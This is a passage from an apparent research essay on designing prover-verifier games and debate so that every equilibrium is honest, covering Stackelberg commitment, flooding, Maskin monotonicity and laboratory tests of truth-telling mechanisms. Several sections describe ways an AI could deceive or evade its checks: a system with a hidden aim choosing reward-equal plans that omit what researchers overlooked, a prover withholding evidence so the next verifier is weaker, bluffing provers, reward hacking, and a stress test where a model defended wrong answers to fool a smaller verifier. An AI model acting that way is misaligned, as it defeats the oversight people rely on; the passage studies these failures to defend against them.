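log(*x* / (1 − *x*)) = (2*x* − 1) / (2*λ*) + log(*x*₀ / (1 − *x*₀)).

Jacob and colleagues set the penalty weight *λ* to 0.1. If the players start with *x* at 60%, they end with it at 99.5%. The reverse equilibrium, with *x* at about 1%, still exists, but the players never reach it because the learning rule keeps *x* on the same side of 50% as its starting value. The reverse equilibrium would disappear if *λ* were above about 0.17, or if *λ* stayed at 0.1 and the starting value were above 86%.

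If the players instead start at 40%, the same rule takes them to 0.5%. They become almost certain that Obama was born in Nairobi, because the original model gave that answer a slightly higher probability.

The results on real questions fit this picture. On hard school science questions, the method raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a small language model, from 47.3% to 58.3%. A model from the same family nine times its size scored 56.0%. On TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, LLaMA-7B improved only from 33.4% to about 34.5%. A 13-billion-parameter model rose from 33.1% to as much as 39.8% on TruthfulQA, but using its starting grades alone gave 39.1%.

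Anchoring a debater to human language involves the same trade-off. It discourages private codes, so a person has a better chance of following the argument. But it penalises unusual text whether or not the text is false, so it may penalise a common misconception in plain English less than an unfamiliar truth.

### When many good answers earn the same reward

Answers that differ in content, not just in wording, can earn the same reward. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that advises researchers on which experiments to run. Many plans may earn the same reward, so a system with a hidden aim could always choose one that serves that aim without losing any reward. For instance, it could repeatedly leave out something the researchers had overlooked.

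They propose a zero-sum game to make such choices unpredictable. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil", and Alice then produces an output. If the test doesn't flag it, Alice wins. If it does, Bob wins as long as he can produce an unflagged output that scores about as well. Suppose there are four equally good plans and Bob's test flags one of them. If Alice always proposes the same plan, Bob can learn to flag it and win every time. If she picks each plan with equal probability, he wins only a quarter of the time, whichever one he flags.

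With unlimited computing power, Alice's equilibrium strategy is to choose among all high-reward outputs with equal probability. If every bad output also has a good one nearby with a similar reward, as Pfau and Irving assume, at least half of Alice's outputs are good. An ordinary bonus for randomness has the same ideal solution, but a model writing code could collect much of that bonus by varying variable names. Pfau and Irving hope to avoid this by limiting Bob to tests that a short prompt can describe, since no short prompt describes an arbitrary set of names.

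A commenter on the proposal objected that Bob could also flag harmless outputs, which might push an honest Alice towards harmful ones, and saw no way to reduce the share of bad outputs from half to almost none. The reply was that bad outputs should be rare among those with a high reward, so choosing evenly among them would seldom produce a bad one. But the reply conceded that where a single bad output could be catastrophic, the game needs a very strong assumption, which probably doesn't hold for backdoors in code.

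The commenter preferred to penalise the system for departing from what a person would have done next. The defence of the game was that this penalty would limit the system to roughly human ability and require a continuing supply of human work for comparison. The proposal came without experiments. One test suggested in the discussion was to train a model to imitate code with security flaws, have it play the game, and measure how quickly the rate of flaws returns to normal.

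## Does it matter whether the prover or the verifier commits first?

In the proof-or-noise game, the babbling equilibrium persists because neither player gains by deviating alone. It disappears if the verifier can commit to a strategy before the prover chooses one. If the verifier commits to checking, the prover's best reply is to send proofs, and the verifier earns 0.95, compared with 0.60 if it commits to rejecting everything. This still holds when sending a proof lowers the prover's payoff by 0.01.

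In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and plays a best reply. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has chosen the strategy that works out best for it given how the follower will reply. A Nash equilibrium only requires each player's strategy to be a best reply to the other's.

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the difference with a small game. Player 1 chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

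| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so player 2 plays Left and both earn 1. If player 1 can commit to Down, player 2 plays Right and player 1 earns 2. A non-binding promise to play Down would not work, because player 1 would still prefer to switch to Up. Conitzer explains that the best commitment never leaves the leader worse off than in a Nash equilibrium, as long as the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't leave the leader better off either, so the order in which two debaters commit doesn't matter when the judge is fixed.

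The proof-or-noise verifier needs commitment only to reach the honest equilibrium, because checking is its best reply once the prover sends proofs. If the prover instead sent proofs for true claims and nothing for false ones, the verifier could avoid the penalty by accepting every submission without checking it, and the prover would then start submitting noise. That honest arrangement lasts only if the verifier commits to checking.

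### Eight orders of play

Anil and colleagues worked out which orders of play lead to honest protocols. In their game, the verifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, and the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the prover's loss is 0.11 whether or not the claim is true. The verifier's loss is 0.11 if the claim is true and 2.30 if it is false.

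Before the prover sends its message, the prover and verifier must each pick a strategy and the problem must be revealed. These three events can happen in eight orders, counting those in which both players choose at once. For a neural network, picking a strategy means fixing its weights. The table shows, for each order, whether every equilibrium is both complete and sound, meaning that the right prover can always establish a true "yes" and no prover can establish a false one.

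| Order | Every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both players at once, then the problem | No | Coordination problem |
| Problem, then both players at once | No | Trivial verifier |
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Nothing |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | Trivial verifier |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | Flooding |
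| Prover, problem, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |

The coordination problem is the one in the proof-or-noise game. Every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is babbling.

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier picks its strategy after seeing the problem. If the answer is "yes", it can adopt the rule "always say yes", which has zero loss and ignores the prover. Limiting the verifier's computing power doesn't prevent this, because the rule takes no computation. Something similar would happen if a developer fitted a separate verifier to each labelled problem. Reading proofs helps the verifier only if it must use a single rule for many problems.

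If the prover commits first and the verifier then adapts to it, the prover does best under these losses by sending messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues named this failure "flooding", after the media tactic of "flooding the zone" with disinformation.

### The binary erasure channel

A very small game shows how flooding arises, and also why ordinary training can avoid it. The prover sees a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The verifier has to guess the bit from the prover's message, and the prover always wants it to guess 1. The prover can send "0" only if the bit is 0 and "1" only if the bit is 1, but it can send a blank at any time. So "1" is a proof, and a blank proves nothing. (The full version has several blanks, which all work the same way.)

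A prover with a 0 gains nothing by revealing it, so we assume it always sends a blank. We also assume the verifier always gives its best estimate. The table shows what happens as a prover with a 1 proves it more often.

| How often the prover proves a 1 | Verifier's probability of 1 after a blank | Prover's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 47% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.82 |
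| 90% | 9% | 1.32 |
| Always | 0% | infinite |

In the second row, when the bit is 1 and the verifier is held fixed, the prover's loss is 0.75 if it sends a blank and 0 if it sends a proof. Gradient descent therefore makes proofs more frequent. The verifier then becomes less likely to accept blanks, which strengthens the prover's incentive to prove its 1s, and this continues until the verifier accepts nothing but "1". The prover ends up with a higher loss than it started with, although each step lowered its loss against the verifier at the time.

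A prover that commits first has to account for the verifier's reaction, so it compares the losses in the last column, where the lowest is in the top row. In the second row, one more percentage point of proofs lowers the average loss by 0.0037 if the verifier doesn't change, but raises it by 0.0018 once the verifier adjusts. Anil and colleagues prove that this reversal holds throughout the game. Gradient descent leads to the honest protocol if the prover treats the verifier as fixed, but to nothing but blanks if the prover anticipates the verifier's response.

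Babbling is also a Nash equilibrium when the players move simultaneously, with the prover sending only blanks and the verifier always guessing 50%. The theorem assumes that the prover starts with some chance of sending every permitted message, which lets training avoid this outcome. Only a prover with a 1 can send a "1", so the verifier lowers its loss by relying on that message, however rare it is. The verifier loses nothing by reading messages here, so any proof rate above zero is enough, unlike in the proof-or-noise game.

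The restriction on messages matters just as much. If a prover with a 0 could also send "1", it would do so as soon as the verifier began to believe that message. The game would then be cheap talk between opposed players, and the verifier could learn nothing reliable from the messages. The theorem therefore applies to training only where false claims lack convincing proofs.

The proof of convergence also assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. A fast verifier was a danger in the proof-or-noise game because it could learn to ignore the prover's messages, but in this game it never has an incentive to ignore them.

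### Does a prover that commits first always flood?

Flooding depends on the logarithm in the prover's loss, which makes the loss very large when the verifier is sure that the answer is no. The prover therefore does better by keeping the verifier unsure about everything. If the prover's reward were instead the probability that the verifier gives to 1, it would average exactly 50% in every row of the table above, and the prover would have no preference between proofs and blanks.

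With yes-or-no verdicts, as in the proof-or-noise game, a prover that commits to proofs wins 40% of the time. It can raise that to 76% by bluffing, which means committing to make the same bare assertion for all the true claims and 60% of the false ones, and to say nothing about the rest. About 53% of its assertions are then true, so the verifier's best reply is to accept them, and the verifier is right only 64% of the time. None of these three scoring rules gives a prover that commits first a reason to prefer honesty.

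Committing first is less of a problem for a prover when the follower is an opponent and the judge is fixed, which in effect means the judge committed before either of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has the prover commit first and the competing estimator follow. In that setup, a prover that always answers correctly wins against any estimator, so it loses nothing by committing to honesty.

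Ordinary training resembles simultaneous play more than prover-first play, because the prover's gradient is computed with the current verifier held fixed. That could change if the prover took into account that its outputs would train the next verifier. It might then withhold good evidence so that the verifier would never learn to require it.

### Why it helps when the verifier commits first

If the verifier commits first and has a complete and sound strategy available, every equilibrium is complete and sound. When the verifier commits to such a strategy, the prover's best reply is to prove every true claim, and no message can get a false one accepted, so the verifier's loss is zero. Any other strategy gives the verifier a loss above zero. An incomplete strategy will sometimes reject a true claim whatever the prover sends, and an unsound one lets the prover find a message that gets a false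 claim accepted. The verifier therefore always chooses a strategy that is complete and sound.

Commitment removes the bad equilibria. The equilibria under commitment are all Nash equilibria as well, so the players would not later want to abandon them.

The proof assumes that the verifier can carry out some complete and sound strategy. No one knows whether a small network has such a strategy for questions about long research papers or large programs. The proof also assumes that the prover finds its best reply. If the prover overlooks a weakness in the verifier's strategy, the verifier loses nothing by keeping it.

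Kirchner and colleagues extended the theorem to a wider range of rewards. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) extended it to a prover that does not have to solve the problem. A separate solver, already trained for accuracy, produces a solution, and a translator rewrites it in a form the verifier can check. In every equilibrium in which the verifier commits first, the translator keeps the solver's answer and the protocol is complete and sound. Kim and Lee's proof assumes that the verifier could classify every solution perfectly, but such a verifier would hardly need an explanation. Anil and colleagues assumed only a verifier that can recognise good proofs.

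On school mathematics problems, Kim and Lee's translator was right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. A prover trained in the ordinary game was right 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee suggest that the ordinary prover may also have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

### Attacking a frozen verifier

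Anil and colleagues trained their networks with ordinary alternating gradient updates, without a true leader, to look for a Nash equilibrium. They then tested whether the verifier they had found would also do well as a leader. High accuracy during training could not settle this, because a verifier may succeed by spotting a "tell", an accidental feature of the current prover's messages that correlates with the right answer. A new prover would not have the same tell.

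They therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They kept training the prover against it, and separately, without a prover, they used an optimiser to adjust each message until it was as convincing as possible. For comparison, they also attacked verifiers trained with cooperative provers, which had always been trained to help the verifier be right.

| Frozen verifier | True claims accepted | False claims rejected, new prover | False claims rejected, optimised messages |
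|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel, trained in the game | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Erasure channel, cooperative prover | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus signs, trained in the game | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Plus signs, cooperative prover | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The paper calls its scores for false claims both "precision" and "specificity". Only specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, can be zero when the verifier accepts every true claim.

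The cooperative verifiers failed completely because they had never faced a deceptive prover in training. This is strong evidence that an adversarial prover matters. The evidence that training reliably finds a sound verifier is weaker. In the erasure experiment, the researchers trained until the frozen verifier passed the tests. In the plus-sign experiment, they reported the best of four runs, at the point in training where the verifier best resisted attack. Its performance fluctuated throughout training.

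Teaching the prover to solve the plus-sign task beforehand sped up training considerably, because its early messages then contained useful features and the verifier was less likely to ignore them. Too much of this preparation made the results worse.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

The theorem for leading verifiers requires a protocol with no errors. Real verifiers make errors, and Hammond and Adam-Day show that equilibria and good protocols then no longer match. They call a protocol valid if its worst error rate on true claims and its worst error rate on false claims add up to less than 1. In a valid protocol, every true claim, with the right prover, is more likely to be accepted than any false claim, so repeating the exchange many times can tell them apart.

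A valid protocol need not be an equilibrium. In one example, the verifier accepts every true claim, but it accepts one of the false claims 3/8 of the time after one message and 5/8 of the time after another. The protocol is valid with either message, but a prover that sends the first message can gain by switching to the second.

They argue that an equilibrium need not be valid either, because the verifier minimises its average loss and can neglect rare problems. Suppose it can mix two rules. The first accepts all true claims and rejects each false one 40% of the time. The second is right about everything except two rare claims, one true and one false, which it always gets wrong. If each rare claim makes up 0.5% of cases and the rest are evenly divided between true and false, the verifier minimises its average loss by using the first rule only 3% of the time. It is then wrong about each rare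 claim more than 95% of the time, even though using the first rule alone would have been valid.

Their remedy is to score both players on the worst case. The verifier minimises the sum of its worst error rates on true and false claims. The prover scores better when the worst error rate is low on true claims and high on false ones. If a valid protocol exists, the valid protocols are then exactly the approximate equilibria when the verifier commits first. But the worst case is hard to measure from a sample of problems. If an adversary can choose any problem, one option is to have it search for those on which the verifier does worst.

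Their protocol, which they call a neural interactive proof, also lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds. With a single message, a prover can establish only claims that have a short proof. Questions let the verifier test much more. For example, it can check whether two networks of points and links have the same structure by picking a random point in one and asking for the matching point in the other. In experiments on this task, verifiers that could ask questions learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly, while the single-message protocol brought no improvement.

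Hammond and Adam-Day also trained language models to check whether programs met their specifications. Letting the verifier ask questions raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. A version with two provers that could not communicate had the fewest programs that the verifier always misjudged. The training method made some verifiers too ready to reject, because it kept only exchanges in which the verifier had guessed correctly. Replacing a gradually changing share of the verifier's guesses with the true answers greatly reduced this tendency.

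### Approximating commitment in training

Two networks that keep learning never fully commit. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, approximate a leader by making it learn more slowly than the follower and adding a term to its gradient for how the follower will react. Suppose that the proof-or-noise verifier checks 20% of the time and the prover sends proofs in 10% of true cases. If the prover's behavior stayed fixed, more checking would lower the verifier's payoff, because 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.05 is −0.01. But if each extra percentage point of checking would raise the proof rate by one point, the extra term, which slow learning alone would not supply, is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The total is then +0.07, so the verifier should check more.

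Fiez and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, their method can settle stably only at Stackelberg equilibria. The guarantee is weaker for games that are not zero-sum, such as prover-verifier games. Hammond and Adam-Day also say the extra term is impractical to compute for a large prover, and they did not use it in their experiments.

Published training runs differ on which player should learn faster. In the erasure experiment, Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for every prover update to keep it from ignoring the prover early on, although a slow leader requires the reverse. In the plus-sign experiment, they began with equal updates and gave the prover up to 15 updates per step once the verifier was doing well. A sensible general schedule might update the verifier faster until it starts using the messages, then update the prover faster to look for weaknesses. However, if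 checking lowers the verifier's payoff, a fast-learning verifier may stop reading the messages too soon.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes a game between two language models in which the follower's learning rate is only 2.5 times the leader's, whereas the theory assumes that this ratio grows without limit. The follower also sees the leader's response before writing its own, so it can react to that response without further training.

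A cruder method is to train in rounds, as Kirchner and colleagues and Kim and Lee do. The verifier is frozen while the prover trains, so within each round it has committed first. But the theorem assumes that the verifier anticipates the next prover, and here it has only learned from earlier ones. Kim and Lee partly compensate by training each verifier on outputs from all previous rounds, with slightly more than half the weight on the latest. Their translator needed more training steps to find convincing false proofs in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

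Freezing a verifier commits it to a strategy, but that strategy may be bad. Garrido-Merchán describes reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward without doing what its designers wanted, as a follower's best reply to a badly specified commitment. A language model used as a verifier carries this risk even without training. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that near the limit of its competence, such a verifier may reject sound arguments or miss the flaw in a false one, so completeness and soundness are not guaranteed.

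Stress tests can estimate how large the risk is. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions, and the verifier, an unchanged Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 6.1% of those answers. When the researchers also told the prover that the verifier was a smaller model and told it to keep up a convincing defence, the rate was 9.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. These provers followed instructions and were not trained against the verifier, so the test was much milder than the attacks by Anil and colleagues. Provers trained to exploit the verifier's mistakes could well do better, and only a test with such provers would approximate the best reply that the theorem requires.

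## What does it take to design a game in which every equilibrium is honest?

A verifier that commits first can remove the bad equilibria, but only if it has a complete and sound strategy to commit to. Economists have long studied how to choose a game's rules more generally so that self-interested players produce a desired result. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, split this problem into two requirements, which together define full implementation: some equilibrium must give the desired result, and no equilibrium may give a different one. The second is harder to check because the designer has to rule out every dishonest combination of strategies as an equilibrium, including those nobody has thought of. The peer-scoring theorem of Bergemann and colleagues meets only the first requirement, and they leave robust full implementation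 to future work.

### Maskin's condition

The economist Eric Maskin showed that a game can fully implement a rule for choosing outcomes in Nash equilibrium only if the rule satisfies a condition now called Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the designer wants outcome *a* in one situation, and in a second situation no player prefers any outcome to *a* that they didn't already prefer to it in the first. The designer must then want *a* in the second situation too.

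It is necessary because any equilibrium that leads to *a* in the first situation is also an equilibrium in the second. In the first situation, a player who deviates gets an outcome they like no better than *a*. The same deviations lead to the same outcomes in the second situation, and the player still likes none of them better than *a*. The strategies therefore still lead to *a*, which makes this a bad equilibrium if the designer wanted a different outcome there.

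When debaters argue fixed sides, neither one's ranking of the verdicts changes with the truth, so cheap talk between them cannot guarantee the correct verdict.

Aghion and colleagues use a less extreme example from Hart and Moore. A good is worth either 10 or 14 to a buyer. The buyer and seller both know which, but a court cannot tell. The designer wants the buyer to pay what the good is worth. Raising the value from 10 to 14 doesn't make buying the good for 10 less attractive to the buyer relative to any alternative, and it doesn't change the preferences of the seller, who cares only about money. Maskin's condition therefore requires the price to stay at 10, but the designer wants it to rise to 14. Any game with an equilibrium in which the low-value good sells for 10 also has a Nash equilibrium in which the high-value good sells for 10.

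### A report, a challenge and a test

In 1988, Moore and Repullo got around this limit by using games with several stages and counting only subgame-perfect equilibria. In these equilibria, each player's strategy is a best reply from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. This requirement excludes equilibria that depend on threats a player would not carry out.

In the example, the buyer first reports whether the value is high or low. If the report is "high", the buyer pays 14 and the game ends. If it is "low", the seller can accept 10 or challenge the report. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can then buy the good for 6. If the buyer does, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

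| After a report of "low" | Good is worth 14 | Good is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain from accepting the offer of 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Buyer's gain from refusing it | 7 | 5 |
| Seller's payoff from challenging | 15 | −4 |
| Seller's payoff from not challenging | 10 | 10 |

The table leaves out the buyer's fine, which the buyer has already paid and cannot recover. The buyer accepts the offer only if the report was a lie, so the seller gains by challenging lies and loses by challenging the truth. A buyer who lies about a high value therefore ends with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, compared with 0 for telling the truth. Honesty is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

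This closely resembles debate. One player makes a claim, an opponent who also knows the truth can object, and a test that is easy to run settles the dispute. Here the buyer's choice reveals the truth without anyone checking it, because the good's value affects which option the buyer prefers. In debate, the judge checks the disputed point. A debater who only wants to win has no such preference, so a designer cannot use this test in debate without giving the debaters some stake in the truth.

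Training also doesn't guarantee a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose the buyer always says "low" and would refuse any offer, and the seller never challenges. With a high-value good, the buyer gains 4, and a seller who challenged would get 7 − 9 = −2 instead of 10, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It isn't subgame-perfect, because a buyer who faced the offer would prefer accepting it for 8 to refusing it for 7. But if the seller never challenges, the buyer never faces the offer and training never corrects its response. The designer would have to force enough challenges during training for the buyer to learn to accept, when accepting is better by only 1.

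### When players are slightly unsure

Moore and Repullo assumed that both players know the value for certain and that each knows the other knows it. Aghion and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on this assumption.

Suppose the two values are equally likely, the seller misjudges about one good in a hundred, and the buyer makes far fewer mistakes. If buyers are honest, a seller who thinks the good is valuable but hears the buyer say "low" should conclude that the mistake is probably the seller's own. With the error rates in Aghion and colleagues' example, the odds of this are 200 to 1. The seller therefore doesn't challenge, which lets a buyer with a high-value good lie safely, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues prove that no equilibrium approaches honest play as these errors shrink towards zero. A weak critic facing a strong and usually honest debater could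 have the same difficulty, because when it thinks it has found a flaw, the most likely explanation may be its own error.

A different pattern of errors brings back the bad equilibrium. Suppose that when the players' signals disagree, the low one is usually right. In this equilibrium, the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would take this as a mistake by a seller with a low signal, conclude that the good was worth only 10, and refuse the offer. The threat to refuse is now credible, which it was not when both players knew the value. A seller with a high signal would get about −2 by challenging and 10 by staying silent.

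The problem extends beyond these particular numbers. Aghion and colleagues prove that if a game with finitely many situations and strategies fully implements a rule that violates Maskin's condition, arbitrarily small amounts of uncertainty can give it a bad equilibrium. This holds even under sequential equilibrium, a refinement that requires sensible play at every stage given the players' beliefs.

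*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) replies that each player usually knows its own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only uncertainty that fits this assumption. This excludes the bad equilibrium above, in which the buyer has to trust the seller's signal about how much the buyer values the good, but not the failure of honesty, in which the buyer is better informed. In debate, the players are unsure about facts rather than their own preferences, so nothing guarantees that the debater who makes a claim knows more about it than the one who objects.

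### Laboratory tests

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, had volunteers play a similar game. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the intended price was half its value. A challenged buyer paid a fine of 25 and could then buy the good for 25 if the report was "low" or for 75 if it was "high". If the buyer refused, the seller also paid 25 and nobody got the good.

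The later stages worked almost as predicted. Sellers challenged over 90% of lies and less than 5% of true reports. Buyers accepted the offer over 90% of the time after a lie and never after a true report. At these rates, reporting a high value truthfully earns the buyer at least 32 on average, while lying earns at most 24. Yet buyers with high-value goods lied more than 30% of the time.

Many buyers feared that the seller would challenge a true report. Even a buyer who expects the seller to challenge every lie does better by lying if the chance of a challenge to a true report is above 25%. When the researchers barred sellers from challenging a report of "high", lies became much rarer. Most buyers who told the truth still believed that lying would pay better, so much of the honesty came from their own preference for telling the truth. Tests on language models that already tend to be honest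 could likewise overstate how much of the honesty is due to the rules.

Lies about a high value became 15 to 25 percentage points more common when the players' information was right only 90% or 95% of the time, and they did not decline with experience. Lies were about as common when the information was right 99% of the time as when it was right 95% of the time. With uncertain information, lies remained common even when sellers could not challenge a report of "high".

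AI systems could get stuck lying even if they have no fear. Suppose an untrained seller challenges half of all reports at random. When the value is high, telling the truth earns the buyer 5 on average and lying earns 40, so the buyer learns to lie. The seller soon learns to challenge lies, which lowers the buyer's payoff from lying to 20. But by then the buyer has stopped reporting "high", so the seller never learns that challenging such reports loses money. Telling the truth would therefore still earn the buyer only 5, and the buyer keeps lying.

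Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that people also retaliate. In their experiment, a seller could work hard to make a good worth 260 to the buyer instead of 120. The buyer could report a value from 100 to 300. Reporting 240 for a good worth 260 lowered the price by only 15. If the seller challenged this small lie, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and could then buy the good for 245. The buyer would gain 15 by accepting this offer, but could make the seller 745 worse off by refusing it. A buyer willing to give up about two cents to make the seller lose a dollar would therefore refuse.

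*Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), an earlier version of the study, reports that buyers refused about 80% of offers. Sellers expected this, and the *Online Appendix* to the 2021 paper shows that after high effort they challenged reports of 240 only 18% of the time. Buyers expected sellers to let small lies pass, and told such lies 54% of the time after high effort and 61% after low effort. When players could opt out of the mechanism, most pairs did without it.

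In one of several variations, Fehr and colleagues cut the fine to 80 and lowered all the initial prices by 20. Sellers then challenged every small lie after high effort, but in 41% of high-effort cases buyers instead reported 100, the lowest possible value. Nearly all of these buyers accepted the offer that followed the challenge. Lying this way guaranteed them 75, whereas a true report earned 90 without a challenge and −80 with one. The lie was therefore the better choice for any buyer who thought the chance of a true report being challenged was more than 9%.

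A more successful version made the seller report a value too. If the two reports differed, the seller immediately paid a fine, which was meant to make the seller angry enough to challenge a lie. Fehr and colleagues report high rates of truth-telling. They also prove that honesty is an equilibrium for a wider range of vengeful players under these rules than under the original ones. But for some of these players, the original rules had only honest equilibria, and the new rules add one in which both report 240 for a good worth 260. So a change that makes honesty easier to sustain can make it harder to ensure that every equilibrium is honest.

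Revenge may matter less for AI systems, since a system trained only on reward has no reason to give up reward to retaliate. A language model that has learned from human text might still retaliate at first.

### Proofs with several self-interested provers

Theoretical computer scientists have studied the same problem with a verifier that can check evidence. In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017) study a verifier with limited computing power that pays several powerful provers, each of which wants to maximise its own payment. In one example, two provers, Merlin and Megan, help the verifier decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Merlin answers "no" or supplies a colouring. If Merlin supplies one, Megan either agrees that it is valid or names a link whose two ends have the same colour,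 and the verifier looks up only those two points.

| What happens | Merlin's payment | Megan's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin says "no" | $1 | none |
| Merlin sends a colouring and Megan agrees | $2 | $1 |
| Megan names a link that is wrongly coloured | $0 | $2 |
| Megan names a link that is correctly coloured | $2 | $0 |

If a valid colouring exists, Merlin gets $2 by sending it, whatever Megan does. If none exists, every colouring he could send contains a bad link, and Megan earns more by naming one than by agreeing, so Merlin does better by saying "no". So every Nash equilibrium of this game gives the verifier the right answer, even those that are not subgame perfect.

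Maskin's condition does not prevent this, because the verifier looks at the evidence, so the same objection earns Megan $2 when it is correct and nothing when it is wrong. The payments also give Megan a reason to agree with a correct answer, which a debater assigned to attack it in a zero-sum debate would not have.

In many harder problems, the verifier can't look up an error so easily. For these, Chen and colleagues use a protocol in which one prover first says "yes" or "no". After a "no", both provers receive 1/2. After a "yes", the verifier questions them separately, and each receives 1 if their answers pass a joint test and −1 if they fail. Suppose the right answer is "yes", but each prover would give useless answers under questioning. The provers then have the same coordination problem as in the proof-or-noise game. Neither can pass the test alone, so neither gains by improving its own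 answers, and the first prover does best to say "no" and take 1/2.

Chen and colleagues exclude this outcome by restricting which equilibria count. At every point in the game, a player's choice must be a best reply. If the equilibrium never reaches that point, the choice must be best whatever the player believes about how the game got there. This requirement alone would exclude the buyer's refusal in Aghion and colleagues' bad equilibrium, which makes sense only if the buyer believes the good is worth little. Then, working backwards from the end of the game, they keep only equilibria that, in each self-contained part of the game, give every player involved at least as much as any rival equilibrium. Useless answers fail this test because both provers would earn 1 instead of −1 by answering well. A protocol is correct if at least one equilibrium survives and the verifier gets the right answer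 with certainty in every equilibrium that does.

This is a weaker guarantee than correctness in every Nash equilibrium. It depends on the provers never settling on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them, which ordinary training does not ensure.

The size of the incentives also matters. Chen and colleagues say a protocol has a utility gap of *u* if, whenever the verifier gets a wrong answer, some prover could have earned more than 1/*u* extra by playing its part properly, so a smaller *u* means a stronger incentive. If *u* grows only polynomially with the length of the question, such protocols can solve every problem in the class P^NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Chen and colleagues conclude that these provers are more useful to a verifier than provers in a zero-sum contest. If *u* may grow exponentially, the protocols can in theory solve still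 more problems, but they rely on differences in payment too small to be meaningful.

### Rewards that depend on disagreement

Bergemann and colleagues obtain a unique equilibrium for two agents whose biases the designer doesn't know. Both agents see the correct number, and each chooses a number. The designer wants both to choose the correct one, but each agent prefers a number that is off by its own bias. An agent's loss is the square of the distance between the number it chooses and the number it prefers.

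Bergemann and colleagues point out that penalising the agents for disagreeing pushes them towards each other but not necessarily towards the truth, since they could agree by choosing the same fixed number. The agents' own preferences don't solve this problem. If their biases are +0.3 and −0.1, and both face the same heavy penalty on the squared difference between their numbers, they almost agree on a number that is 0.1 too high, the average of their biases.

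The solution is to give the two agents different penalties. To do this, the designer must know how the agents' biases are related, but not their values. The general theorem requires the pair of biases to lie on a known curve that slopes downwards through the origin, so the agents are biased in opposite directions and either bias determines the other.

Suppose the designer knows that agent 2's bias always has the opposite sign to agent 1's and is a third as large. If *D* is the difference between their numbers and *η* is a small positive number that the designer chooses, the theorem gives these rewards:

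- agent 1 receives −3*D*²/(4*η*) + *D*²/2
- agent 2 receives −*D*²/(4*η*) + *D*²/2.

When *η* is small, agent 1 faces about three times agent 2's penalty for disagreement, which offsets agent 1's larger bias. With biases of +0.3 and −0.1 and *η* at 0.1, agent 1 chooses a number that is 0.02 too high, and agent 2 chooses one that is 0.02 too low. With *η* at 0.01, both errors shrink to 0.002. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique for every pair of biases on the curve and every correct number, and that the expected loss approaches zero as *η* does. In equilibrium, *D*/*η* equals the difference between the two biases. That difference and the curve together determine both biases, and the rewards correct for them.

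If the designer is wrong about the curve, the equilibrium is still unique but may be dishonest. Suppose agent 2's bias is really +0.1. With *η* at 0.1, the agents choose numbers 0.16 and 0.14 too high. They differ by only 0.02, so a designer who judged the scheme by their agreement would think it was working. Reducing *η* brings their answers closer together, but both errors approach 0.15. If the two agents have exactly the same bias, as two copies of one model might, they never disagree and the rewards do not correct them.

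Bergemann and colleagues regard the best way to couple rewards when biases do not lie on a known curve as an open problem.

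## Which changes to the rules of debate are meant to remove dishonest equilibria?

Debate researchers have usually watched debates, found a way for a liar to win, and changed the rules to stop it, rather than designing a game from scratch so that every equilibrium is honest. Each rule change should raise *p*, the chance that the truth beats a lie, above one half for some kind of lie, so that mutual lying is no longer an equilibrium.

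### Questioning a copy of the opponent

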